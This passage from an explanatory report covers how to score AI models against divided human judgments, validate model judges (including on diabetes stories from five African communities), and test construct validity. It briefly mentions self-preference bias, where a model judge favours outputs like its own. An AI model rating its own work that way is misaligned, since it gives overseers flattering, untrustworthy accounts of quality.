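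The same reasoning applies to the web pages. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.368, another designer's scores should correlate at about 0.48 with the average of three. The seven frontier models in that study reached correlations of 0.50 to 0.57. They still had room to improve, because a model that exactly predicted the average opinion of all such designers would reach about 0.80, the square root of 0.637.

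*TasteBench* (2026) expresses a model's performance as a number of people. In a test of which foods taste alike, the best combination of models judged 68.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 65.0% for the median untrained taster, which made it equivalent to about two tasters. This measure is easier to interpret than "better than human", but it still reflects agreement with a group, not with any particular person in it.

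### Choosing a scoring rule

The joke with a 70/30 split also shows how much a model's score depends on the scoring rule. Two alternatives to counting matches are *cross-entropy*, −Σ pᵢ log₂ qᵢ, and *Manhattan distance*, Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|, where pᵢ is the share of people who gave answer i and qᵢ is the probability the model assigned to it. Lower scores are better on both.

| Model's answers (accept/reject) | Majority label | Agreement with a random person | Cross-entropy (bits) | Manhattan distance |
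|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | Correct | 70% | Infinite | 0.6 |
| 90/10 | Correct | 66% | 1.10 | 0.4 |
| 70/30 | Correct | 58% | 0.88 | 0 |
| 50/50 | Tie | 50% | 1.00 | 0.4 |

The model that reproduces the human split scores best under cross-entropy and Manhattan distance, but a more one-sided model scores higher when the metric is agreement with randomly chosen people. Majority accuracy gives the first three models the same score. It is still suitable when a user needs a single answer and the developer has decided that the majority should prevail.

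Cross-entropy has awkward properties too. It gives an infinite penalty to a model that assigns zero probability to an answer a rater chose, and it ranks the 90/10 model below a coin flip. A perfect model scores 0.88 here but would score 0 on a unanimous item, so the average depends on how much the raters disagree on the items. As *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) notes, the Kullback-Leibler divergence differs from cross-entropy only by the entropy of the human answers. Subtracting that entropy, 0.88 bits in this example, would give a perfect model 0 on every item.

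Since 2021, researchers have compared methods in a series of competitions on learning from disagreement. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) describe the third in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. They dropped cross-entropy, citing earlier research on its counterintuitive behaviour, and used the Manhattan distance for answers with no order. For rating scales they used the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability has to move along the scale to match the raters' answers. If everyone rates a remark 6 out of 6 for sarcasm, a model that predicts 5 is off by 1 and a model that predicts 1 is off by 5. The Manhattan distance, like the Jensen-Shannon measures, would give both models the same score.

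In the first of the competition's two tasks, systems predicted the distribution of responses to each item. In the second, they predicted each rater's answer. The table compares the best system on the second task with a baseline that always gives the most common answer. An error of 0 is perfect, and on the rating scales a small miss counts less than a large one.

| What people judged | Raters in the pool | Error of the baseline | Error of the best system |
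|---|---|---|---|
| Irony in online replies | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Sarcasm, from 1 to 6 | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 0.345 | 0.124 |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 4 | 0.362 | 0.080 |

Predicting each rater's judgments worked very well when the same four people had judged every item and explained their answers. It barely helped on irony, where only the winning team did significantly better than the baseline. Leonardelli and colleagues suspect that the large number of raters made that task harder.

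The three top-ranked teams all predicted individual raters' answers first and then combined the predictions into a distribution. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, for example, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a language model examples of each rater's earlier answers. The winning team found that such examples helped a great deal, while the rater's age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference. Another team, using a smaller model, did improve its predictions by including nationality and ethnicity. But every rater in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition does not show how well any of these systems would predict a new rater's answers.

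Scoring a model separately for each group of raters is a compromise between scoring it against the whole population and against each individual. Suppose the 70/30 split on the joke comes from 200 city-dwellers, 90% of whom accept it, and 100 villagers, 30% of whom do. A model that always accepts the joke agrees with 90% of the city-dwellers and 30% of the villagers, while one that predicts the overall split perfectly is wrong about both groups. Reporting the groups separately reveals this, provided the designer chose the right groups. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters by how often they agree, without assuming that age or nationality divides them. Models trained on these groups did better than ones trained on majority labels or on each rater separately.

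All rules that use a response distribution need enough ratings to estimate it. With three raters, an item that divides the population 70/30 will get a unanimous verdict 37% of the time, and a model that correctly predicts a split will lose marks in those cases. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses the bias that arises when researchers use disagreement among a few raters to calculate the best accuracy a model could reach.

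### Keeping only the clearer cases

A designer can also limit the test to items people mostly agree on. Baig and colleagues did this for AI safety research, where nobody has an answer key for which proposals deserve funding or time. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and four researchers scored each one from 1 to 5, discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. They had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

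Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. After discussion, overall agreement was 49%, but when the researcher reported strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. Discussion therefore seems to have helped only with the judgements people felt sure about, and the evidence for that comes from just 65 comparisons. Requiring a gap of at least two points between the proposals raised agreement to around 80%.

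The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would match its labels 77% of the time. A more common calculation, using only researchers who scored both proposals in a pair, gives 83% but covers just 50 pairs. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to 50%.

The gap between 60% and 77% is less certain than it appears, partly because four proposals occur in ten pairs each. On the 52 pairs without them, the estimate for people is about 70% and Fable 5 scored 62%. Each label is also one researcher's preference. On 16 pairs, most comparisons with other researchers' scores disagreed with the label, so a model that agreed with those researchers would be marked wrong.

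A model can also disagree with people for several reasons. When Fable 5 could see the questions, it matched 69% of the labels on pairs of proposals written for different questions, but only 31% on the 18 pairs written for the same question. The rubric told raters not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models' explanations suggest that the models often did. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, Fable 5's score on the same-question pairs rose to 47%.

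## Using a model in place of human raters

Tan and colleagues had about 263,000 conversations to score in their test of AI assistants across East and Southeast Asia. At five minutes each, a person would need roughly 22,000 hours, so they used a model judge. Researchers usually do this to save money and time. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) mention in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that a model also doesn't get tired, but they complain that many researchers never measure how well their judge agrees with people.

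To set up a model as a judge, a builder writes a prompt containing the output to be rated, instructions for rating it and the permitted answers, such as yes or no, or a score from 1 to 5. The instructions often include a rubric, and may also include a few rated examples or a reference, such as an expert's answer to the same question.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) reports that builders also value repeatability. But judges do not always give the same response the same score. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges scored the same response ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent score. Averaging several runs reduces this variation, but not the errors that a judge makes every time.

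Before a model judge replaces human raters, its builder has to show that it agrees with the relevant community on the relevant items about as well as another member of that community would. Agreement of 85% is excellent if another member would reach 80%, but poor if they would reach 95%.

Some model judges do well on narrow questions. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two models judged whether replies were in line with a documented norm, and each agreed with human annotators about 86% of the time (a kappa of 0.72 or 0.73). When a model and the annotators disagreed, the model was usually stricter.

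A model may agree with human raters on one criterion but not on another. For *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a human annotator scored 1,238 answers. Their weighted kappa was 0.83 for language quality but about 0.1 for two of the other criteria, on which Gemini's average scores were around ten times the human's. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) makes the general point that linguistic and cultural competence can be independent.

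### Stories from five African communities

*Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) checked judges against people in one community at a time. It used 199 illustrated stories about living with type 2 diabetes, about 40 for each of five communities: the Hausa in Nigeria, the Kikuyu and Luo in Kenya, the AmaXhosa in South Africa and the Xichangana community in Mozambique. Seven language models wrote the stories, in Portuguese for the Xichangana community and in English for the others. An image generator illustrated each of the four paragraphs in every story.

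Nineteen people rated stories about their own communities. After practising on 20 stories, they marked the phrases and parts of pictures that influenced them, then scored each story from 0 to 100 for cultural alignment. They also discussed the stories in focus groups.

Raters considered 86% of the marked phrases and 74% of the marked picture regions culturally connected to their community. But stories with many local details could still get the culture wrong. Kikuyu, Luo and AmaXhosa raters all found sadza, a Zimbabwean food, in stories about their own communities. One story treated umxhentso, an AmaXhosa dance, as something to eat. A Xichangana rater objected to a patient wearing a hat during a hospital consultation, which is disrespectful there. Another noticed that the Portuguese sounded Brazilian. Other stories had no obvious mistakes but could have been set anywhere.

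Five multimodal models then judged the same stories: Kimi-K2.6, Gemma-4-31B, GPT-5.5 and two sizes of Qwen-3.5. Each judge received the text, the pictures, a profile of the main character and the raters' scoring rubric, and had to quote evidence for its score. The prompt included no examples of how the community had rated other stories. Ochieng and colleagues averaged each judge's scores over three runs.

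The table shows how strongly the judges' scores correlated with the community's average scores, and how far the judges' averages were above or below the community's. The values in the column for one more rater are estimates calculated from the reported agreement between raters. Each is the square root of the product of the reliability of one rating and the reliability of the average.

| Community | Raters | Average human score | Correlation expected of one more rater | Correlation of the five judges | Judges' average minus human average |
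|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo | 6 | 65.6 | 0.76 | 0.82 to 0.89 | −6 to +6 |
| Hausa | 3 | 57.4 | 0.87 | 0.67 to 0.80 | +1 to +7 |
| Kikuyu | 4 | 76.2 | 0.72 | 0.50 to 0.64 | −16 to −2 |
| AmaXhosa | 2 | 62.8 | 0.70 | 0.26 to 0.40 | −1 to +15 |
| Xichangana | 4 | 24.5 | 0.47 | 0.39 to 0.51 | +36 to +45 |

The estimates are rough because there were so few raters. They may also be too low, because differences in strictness between raters lower the measure of agreement but don't affect a correlation.

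The model judges were most trustworthy for Luo stories, which they ranked at least as well as another Luo rater probably would. Their correlations with the Hausa raters also look strong, but those raters agreed so closely with each other that an additional rater would probably have done better than the judges. A builder could use the judges to sort Hausa stories roughly and leave close decisions to people.

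For AmaXhosa stories, no judge's correlation with the human raters was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-5.5's average score was almost exactly the same as the raters', but its scores correlated with theirs at only 0.28, so it was poor at telling good stories from bad ones.

Any match between GPT-5.5's average score and the human average was probably a coincidence, because the model's average was between 60 and 63 for every community, while the human averages ranged from 24.5 to 76.2. Some of the human spread may reflect different ways of using the scale, but the Xichangana raters had specific complaints that GPT-5.5's scores did not reflect. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of how well model judges find cultural errors, cites earlier evidence that judges tend to give middling scores in languages with less training data.

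For Xichangana, the judges ranked stories about as well as another rater might, but scored them around 40 points too high. A builder could subtract 40 points, but would first need human ratings to discover the error, and the correction might not work for stories from a different model. Ochieng and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between communities, since only the Xichangana stories were in Portuguese.

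The best judge varied by language. The larger Qwen model had the highest correlation for Hausa and Kikuyu, Kimi for Luo, GPT-5.5 for Xichangana and the smaller Qwen model for AmaXhosa. The results come from one topic and one judge prompt, so a builder testing wedding speeches would need to repeat the check.

Model judges were also much more consistent than human raters in the phrases they quoted as evidence, but their choices overlapped little with the humans' choices. Ochieng and colleagues compared the sets of phrases using F1, a measure of overlap where 1 is a perfect match. Repeated runs of the same judge scored 0.78 against one another, while pairs of human raters scored 0.42. The judges scored only 0.22 against the human raters, even with credit for partial matches.

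### When the average hides a community

Suppose a model labels each of 1,000 stories acceptable or unacceptable, and its labels match people's on 850 of them, or 85%. One community supplied 100 of the stories, and the labels match on only 55 of those, compared with 795 of the other 900, or 88.3%. If another person's labels would match about 84% of the time in every community, the model looks like a good replacement overall but falls about 29 points short in this community.

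This would make it very hard to compare models. Suppose that people in the community would accept 80% of model A's stories and 60% of model B's, and that the judge is equally likely to err in either direction. If people accept a share p of a model's stories, the judge accepts

0.55p + 0.45(1 − p) = 0.45 + 0.10p.

The model rater therefore accepts 53% of A's stories and 51% of B's, shrinking a 20-point difference to 2 points. In the other communities, the same calculation gives 73% and 58%, so the difference between A and B would be 15 points and still obvious.

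The builder could easily miss the problem, because a random sample of 100 stories for checking the judge would include only about ten from this community. A judge that agrees with people 55% of the time will, by luck, agree with them on eight or more of those ten about one time in ten. The builder should sample each community separately, with perhaps 100 stories from each. If the judge fails in one community, people can rate that community's stories, about a tenth of the total, and the judge can rate the rest.

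*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) used model judges to decide whether responses complied with requests to write misinformation. The judges' agreement with people was typically above 85% across languages, but notably lower for Igbo.

### Typical pictures and unfamiliar paintings

Models that judge images can prefer a typical picture to a correct one. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, tested this with pairs of pictures in which the more typical one is wrong. In one example, the prompt describes an unspecified animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct picture shows a cockroach and one branch, while the other shows a more typical animal, a cat, but gets the branch wrong. A judge fails if it scores the cat picture at least as high as the cockroach picture.

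| Share of pairs in which the correct picture won | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of human raters | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| GPT-5 as judge | 56% | 51% | 54% |
| ImageReward, a reward model | 52% | 48% | 62% |
| CLIPScore, a measure of how well a picture matches a text | 25% | 28% | 32% |

Ties count as failures, so GPT-5's results may partly reflect equal scores rather than higher scores for the typical picture. Ties are less likely to explain CLIPScore's results, because its scores are finely graded and should rarely be equal. Roy and colleagues found little difference in visual quality between the two sets of pictures, so visual quality probably doesn't explain why the wrong pictures scored higher.

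These pairs are deliberately difficult, so the failure rates would presumably be lower for ordinary prompts. But the bias matters for cultural tests, in which a correct picture may well be unusual. The pictures of people test associations between religion, nationality or sexual orientation and qualities such as wealth and intellect. A judge that rewards familiar combinations could score a stereotyped picture above one that follows the prompt.

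Roy and colleagues trained their own judge on similar pairs, and it chose the correct picture at least 91% of the time in each category. Its kappa with human choices was only about 0.2, partly because the judge and the human raters both chose the correct picture so often that chance agreement was high. High accuracy on these pairs doesn't show that a judge can assess pictures in general.

Art criticism is harder to judge because the experts disagree too. In *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 15 models write critiques of 294 artworks from Chinese, Western, Japanese, Korean, Islamic and Indian traditions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each critique from 1 to 5 on five qualities, using an expert's critique of the same work as a reference. On a separate set of critiques scored by human experts, agreement between the experts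 (weighted kappa) was 0.54 for coverage and writing quality, but 0.35 for accuracy, depth and fit with the tradition.

Yu and colleagues first compared eight models as possible judges, whose average scores ranged from 3.42 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.52 for GPT-4o. When Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 scored the same 150 critiques, their agreement was −0.50, where 1 is perfect. Yu and colleagues attribute this to judges using the scoring scale differently, but a difference in strictness alone would push the figure towards zero, not below it. A negative value means that critiques one judge scored higher tended to get lower scores from the other.

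Yu and colleagues concluded that a single judge, adjusted to match human scores, is more reliable than an average of two. But on critiques they had not used to fit the adjustment, it reduced the judge's average error only slightly, from 0.454 to 0.446 points, and the error grew by about 6% for Islamic and Indian art. They did not compare the judge's error with the error another expert would make, so it isn't clear that the judge could replace an expert.

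This makes Yu and colleagues' results about the 15 models harder to interpret. Critiques of Western art scored 0.39 points higher than critiques of Chinese art, and 13 of the 15 models showed a gap in that direction. The models may write better about Western art, or the judge may recognise good criticism of it more easily. In a small check, Yu and colleagues removed the label naming the tradition, and the gap grew slightly. They take this as ruling out bias in the judge, but a critique of a Ming-dynasty painting reveals its tradition even without a label, so the judge could still have been biased.

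*Jury Duty* (2026) compared multimodal judges with American and Chinese raters. The judges' average matched the American consensus on American images and the Chinese consensus on Chinese ones, so model judges do not always apply Western taste.

### When judge and model make the same mistake

A model that has wrongly learned that Kikuyu families eat sadza may put the dish in a story about one. A judge model that learned the same error from the same websites will accept the story, and may even give it credit for local knowledge.

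The risk is greatest when a model judges its own work. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) cites research on *self-preference bias*, a judge's tendency to favour outputs like its own. In the art study, Claude Opus 4.5 was both the judge and one of the 15 models evaluated, although Yu and colleagues report that it did not favour its own critiques. Ochieng and colleagues used no model as both writer and judge, but they drew at least one writer and one judge from each of the GPT, Gemma and Qwen families.

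Using a judge from another company reduces self-preference but may not remove shared mistakes, because companies train their models on much of the same text. Adding more judges may not help either. All five judges overrated the Xichangana stories, and their average would still have been 42 points too high. Because the judges agreed, comparing them only with one another would not have revealed the error.

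Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement, because at least one judge must be wrong or using a different standard. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found particularly weak agreement on cultural sensitivity. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites a study in which five judges had an average kappa of about 0.3 across 25 languages and agreed less in languages with less training data.

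A builder can make a model judge rely less on what it learned in training by giving it a written norm or rubric from the community, such as a rule that patients take off their hats in hospital. The Cultural Compass pipeline gives its judges norms this way, but someone still has to check that the judges apply them correctly.

### One judge for everyone, or one for each expert

Experts can apply the same rubric differently, and the rubric does not specify what a model judge should do when they disagree. Hirota and colleagues collected about 3,100 expert scores for 307 product ideas that AI systems had generated from patents. The experts scored up to six qualities, including technical validity and market size. They had at least five years' experience and shared a detailed rubric, but their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was often close to zero and sometimes negative.

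Hirota and colleagues then compared three kinds of judge. One received only the rubric. An *aggregate* judge also received examples of scores from several other experts, while a *personalised* judge was given examples from the expert whose scores it had to predict. None of the examples used the same patent as the idea being scored.

The judge given only the rubric often agreed with experts no better than chance. Personalised judges usually did better than aggregate ones, as in this comparison of how often an idea in the expert's top half was also in the judge's. Choosing at random would give about 50%.

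| Quality | Aggregate judge | Personalised judge |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 59% | 64% |
| Technical validity | 46% | 62% |
| Innovativeness | 68% | 56% |
| Competitive advantage | 66% | 64% |
| User need | 61% | 62% |
| Market size | 49% | 67% |

In one case, an expert rated an idea for customising medical-records software 2 out of 5 for innovativeness. The personalised judge also gave it 2, but the aggregate judge gave it 4. Both judges described the idea similarly but had different thresholds for calling it innovative.

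The aggregate judge did better on innovativeness overall, perhaps because experts shared more of a standard for it. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.33 for ideas in language technology and 0.46 for ideas in materials chemistry. When experts have different standards, an aggregate judge may give scores that none of them would endorse.

Personalised judges only partly solve the problem. With GPT-5 mini, the highest alpha between a personalised judge and the experts was 0.40, for user need, and alpha for competitive advantage was below zero. A builder also needs earlier scores from every expert the judge imitates, and still has to decide which expert's judge to follow when two disagree. But it is more useful to show a company that the technical reviewers reject an idea and the business reviewers like it than to report a single middling score.

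The same approach might help with the African stories. A builder could give the judge several stories that Xichangana raters had scored, including some that scored low. The judge might then learn that fluent Portuguese and a few local names are not enough to earn 65 points, but the builder would have to test it on other stories.

### Checking a judge when several answers are defensible

A single rater can also find both answers to a yes-or-no question reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues point out that the question forces the rater to pick one, and that people and models may pick differently.

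Suppose 30% of raters think that only "acceptable" is a reasonable verdict on a joke, 30% think that only "unacceptable" is, and 40% could defend either. If a quarter of this last group choose "acceptable" when forced, "acceptable" gets 40% of the votes and the majority label is "unacceptable". If three quarters do, it gets 60% and the majority label becomes "acceptable", even though no rater's opinion has changed. A model judge could therefore match the raters on which verdicts are reasonable and still be marked wrong, because it chooses differently when both are defensible.

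Guerdan and colleagues therefore recommend that raters select every answer they consider reasonable. In the example, 70% would select "acceptable" and 70% would select "unacceptable", and the judge should reproduce both figures. The builder then decides how many objections make a joke unsuitable. When the researchers used five commercial models to rate the toxicity of online comments, common validation methods selected a judge that performed as much as 34% worse than the one their approach selected.

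This improves the target but does not show whether the judge is good enough to replace a person. Calderon and colleagues designed the *alternative annotator test* to decide that. It leaves out one human rater at a time and checks whether the judge or that rater agrees better with the remaining raters.

Suppose the test leaves out Amina, who has rated 100 pictures. On 65 pictures, she and the judge agree with the other raters equally well. The judge does better on 15 and Amina on 20, so the judge is at least as good as Amina on 80 pictures, and she is at least as good as the judge on 85. The judge is 5 percentage points behind, but it is also cheaper, so the test allows it to be slightly worse. Calderon and colleagues call this allowance ε and set it at 0.2 for replacing experts and 0.1 for replacing crowdworkers. A standard statistical test then gives

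t = (0.05 − ε) / 0.059.

With ε = 0.2, t is about −2.5, which is strong enough evidence that the judge is within the allowance, so it wins against Amina. With ε = 0.1, t is about −0.8 and the judge does not win. The test repeats this for every rater and corrects for the number of comparisons. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

The procedure needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items. Calderon and colleagues tried it on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompt. Results also varied within datasets. When models rated AI advice to queer teenagers, for example, they all passed on sensitivity but failed on several qualities that called for more emotional understanding.

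Whether a model judge passes the test depends partly on the human raters. Careless raters are easier to beat, so Calderon and colleagues want researchers to report how well the raters agreed. The basic test also favours a judge that always gives the majority's answer, which is a poor choice if the aim is to represent a divided community.

The original test requires the same people to rate all the items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The test repeatedly draws several human ratings for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether disagreement rises by more than a set limit, 10% by default. In trials with 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when each used its best prompt.

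Omar and colleagues warn that a judge can pass the test against the whole pool of raters without agreeing with a smaller group, and they suggest running the test separately for each group. This requires at least three ratings per item from every group. The AmaXhosa stories had only two raters, so a builder would have to recruit another before running the test for that community.

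## Validating, combining and using the scores

A model judge that passes such a test agrees with the raters about as well as another rater would, but the raters may have measured the wrong thing. If they gave high marks to any fluent reply and a developer published those marks as "norm adherence", a judge that matched the raters perfectly would also be scoring fluency.

Psychologists had the same difficulty with personality tests. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) considered qualities, such as proneness to anxiety, for which no outside standard can settle whether a test is right. They proposed stating what else should be true if the test measures the quality, and then checking whether it is. For example, scores on an anxiety test should agree with acquaintances' ratings of how tense somebody is, and should have little to do with social class. They called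 this web of expected relationships a *nomological network*.

The network must be public, because people who define a quality differently will draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. The same evidence will convince the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not. Similarly, someone who thinks a model should warn users about blunders cannot accept a validation study that counted silence as success.

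Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply these ideas to computer systems. They divide construct validity into seven aspects, ranging from whether the results look plausible to what happens when people use them. Like Cronbach and Meehl, they treat validity as a matter of degree, so a designer can only try to refute the claim that the score measures norm adherence and report how well the claim held up, not certify the score as valid.

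### Six checks, in order

The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. The first requires little more than reading the test and the last requires real users, so it makes sense to fix failures in the early checks before going on.

| Question | Test | Result that counts against the score |
|---|---|---|
| Does the test cover the norms that matter? | Compare its items with a list of situations that users face | Important situations are missing, or a few kinds dominate |
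| Does the score agree with other measures of the same thing? | Compare its ranking of models with one from a test that uses other sources and another format | The rankings differ and the definitions don't explain why |
| Is it independent of fluency and general ability? | Polish the prose of some replies without changing the advice, and compare the ranking with general benchmarks | Polish raises the score, or general ability explains nearly all of it |
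| Do groups that should differ get different scores? | Test insiders and outsiders, or one model with and without an etiquette guide | The groups score about the same |
| Is the score stable? | Reword prompts, reorder options and repeat runs | Models change places |
| Does it predict what happens with real users? | Let people use models with different scores and record what happens | Users of the high-scoring models fare no better |

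Coverage is easy to overestimate when a test is large. *AlignCultura*'s dataset has 1,500 items, sorted by UNESCO's classification of culture. They cover 30 of its 46 subdomains, but 771 items, just over half, come from two categories about festivals. Opera, musical instruments and historical sites have one item each. *AlignCultura* says it kept the rare categories for completeness, and that the classification naturally has many of them. But 18 of the 30 subdomains have only 68 items in total, so a model that failed all 68 would lose about 4.5 percentage points.

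Cronbach and Meehl recommend defining the full range of possible items and then sampling from it systematically. For norm adherence, the designer could start with a list of requests that users have made. That list would miss people who have given up on the model because its advice was poor, so the designer should also ask people in each community what they would want to use the model for.

Agreement between two tests is weak evidence that either is valid if both could share the same errors. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. If two programs both count arrests as crimes, their scores will tend to agree, though both miss crimes that never led to an arrest. The etiquette stories from Rao's team and the four-action questions in *CultureForest* both draw on the Cultural Atlas, so a mistake in the Atlas could affect both in the same way.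 Ratings from people who have never seen the Atlas would be a better comparison.

Two tests can also agree because they share a scoring method. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety. They dropped eight benchmarks that had scoring problems or barely separated the models, then compared how the rest ranked the models. A shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they classified format only by whether a benchmark used a model judge, its coefficient rose to 0.526, and a shared concept no longer predicted more similar rankings. Two cultural tests that use a model judge could therefore agree mostly because of the judge.

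Disagreement is harder to interpret. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of the same safety concept, such as refusal or bias, often ranked models quite differently. They point out that the designers may have defined the concept in different ways, so disagreement alone does not make the benchmarks bad. A designer whose norm test disagrees with another should compare the definitions before blaming either test.

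The third check is for anything else the score might be measuring. In one item from BBQ, a widely used benchmark of social bias, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy are closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. A norm test with long, intricate stories could have the same problem.

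Norm adherence need not be completely unrelated to general ability, since a model has to understand a dinner invitation before it can give advice about it. Jacobs and Wallach's standard is that two scores should correlate only as much as the qualities themselves do. A designer can also check whether the norm score adds anything to what a general benchmark already reveals. Suppose the norm score has a correlation of 0.6 with user satisfaction and 0.8 with general ability, and general ability has a correlation of 0.7 with satisfaction. The correlation between the norm score and satisfaction among models of equal general ability is then

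(0.6 − 0.8 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.7²)) ≈ 0.09.

Nearly all of the 0.6 came from general ability, so a developer with these results could have skipped the norm test and used the general benchmark.

For the fourth check, Cronbach and Meehl cite a questionnaire on attitudes to the church, validated by showing that church members and people who did not attend scored differently. They add that the two groups' scores should overlap, and that a test that separates them too neatly is suspect. Egyptians should do better than Ukrainians on questions about Egyptian table manners, but a test on which every Egyptian gets every answer "right" has probably left out the matters Egyptians disagree about. Test designers can also create a difference by adding the relevant etiquette guide to a model's prompt. If the model scores no higher with the guide than without it, either it cannot use the guide or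 the test is not measuring knowledge of etiquette.

Jacobs and Wallach illustrate unstable scores with the case of Tim Clifford, an experienced teacher in New York. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although he is unlikely to have changed that much. Survey tests of AI models can be unstable too. Khan and colleagues found that changes of format often shifted answers more than nationality did. But a designer should expect the same result only if the new wording means the same thing, and a prompt that mentions a funeral instead of a wedding, for example, should get a different reply.

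Companies can also change a model without telling anyone, so a repeat test some months later may measure a different model. For this reason, Nguyen and Ahmad recorded the dates of their queries and checked the models that companies host for drift. They found none.

The last check needs an outcome outside the test, such as how many people in Osaka send the apology a model drafted, or how many recipients find it rude. Simulated users are a poor substitute. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a review of benchmarks for AI agents, reports that they introduce an error of up to 9 percentage points, which differs between demographic groups. When a norm test is based on survey questions, the designer can first check the questions on people. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study of whether people's answers to the World Values Survey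 predict their choices in matching everyday dilemmas.

The designer should repeat this check within each community, because a good overall result can hide a bad result in one community, as it can with model judges. Jacobs and Wallach discuss American health programmes that chose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs. Black and white patients with similar predicted costs did not have similar health, because Black patients had less access to care, which lowered their costs.

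### How often designers report such evidence

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, that introduced benchmarks for language models.

| What the article reported | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| A definition of the quality measured | 78.2% |
| Some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
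| A comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| A comparison with people | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The 53.4% is a lenient count, because it includes articles whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Nearly half of the definitions were of contested concepts. Two experts reviewing the same article agreed moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance), so the percentages are approximate. The review covers all kinds of benchmark, and its articles are now at least two years old. Several cultural tests published since then, such as the rubrics from Johnson's team and the African stories from Ochieng's team, report far more about their raters.

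Evidence about the scoring itself seems to be even rarer. *Measurement Without Validity* examined five published configurations of agent benchmarks and found that none came with a suitable measure of whether its scoring was valid. Several used a fixed rule, such as checking whether the agent reached a certain page. Such a rule gives the same result every time, but someone still has to show that it captures success. For example, an agent buying a gift for new parents in China would pass by reaching the checkout page, even if it had chosen a loudly ticking clock, which would be a poor gift.

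### Why a good score can look weak

A weak correlation with user outcomes does not prove that a score is invalid, because random error in either quantity pulls the correlation towards zero. Statisticians call this *attenuation*. If the errors are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the outcome).

Suppose that norm adherence and user satisfaction have a true correlation of 0.9. The score has a reliability of 0.64, about the same as the average of three designers' ratings of a web page, and the satisfaction survey has a reliability of 0.8. The designer will observe

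0.9 × √(0.64 × 0.8) ≈ 0.64.

Squaring these correlations would suggest that the score accounts for 41% of the variation in satisfaction, when the true figure is 81%. Even a perfect relationship would produce an observed correlation of only 0.72.

The formula also works in reverse. *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, which credits it to Charles Spearman, estimates the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the same square root. This is useful but easy to abuse. If the designer in the example underestimated the two reliabilities as 0.5 and 0.7, the estimated true correlation would be 1.08, which is impossible. Smaller underestimates would produce a believable estimate that is too high, so a designer should publish the uncorrected correlation alongside the corrected one.

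The reliability estimate also has to match the comparison being made. Raters often disagree about competent work, as with the short stories, so a designer comparing models needs the reliability of the differences between models. If the same people rate the replies and fill in the satisfaction survey, the errors in the two measures are not independent. Someone who loves formal prose will reward it both times, which can raise the correlation instead of lowering it.

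The sample for a correlation across models is also small, because each model counts once no matter how many users try it. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.64 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.90. With 50 models, the interval runs from 0.44 to 0.78. A designer who has tested only a few models would learn more by randomly assigning users to a high-scoring or a low-scoring model and comparing the outcomes.

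### Combining scores across cultures

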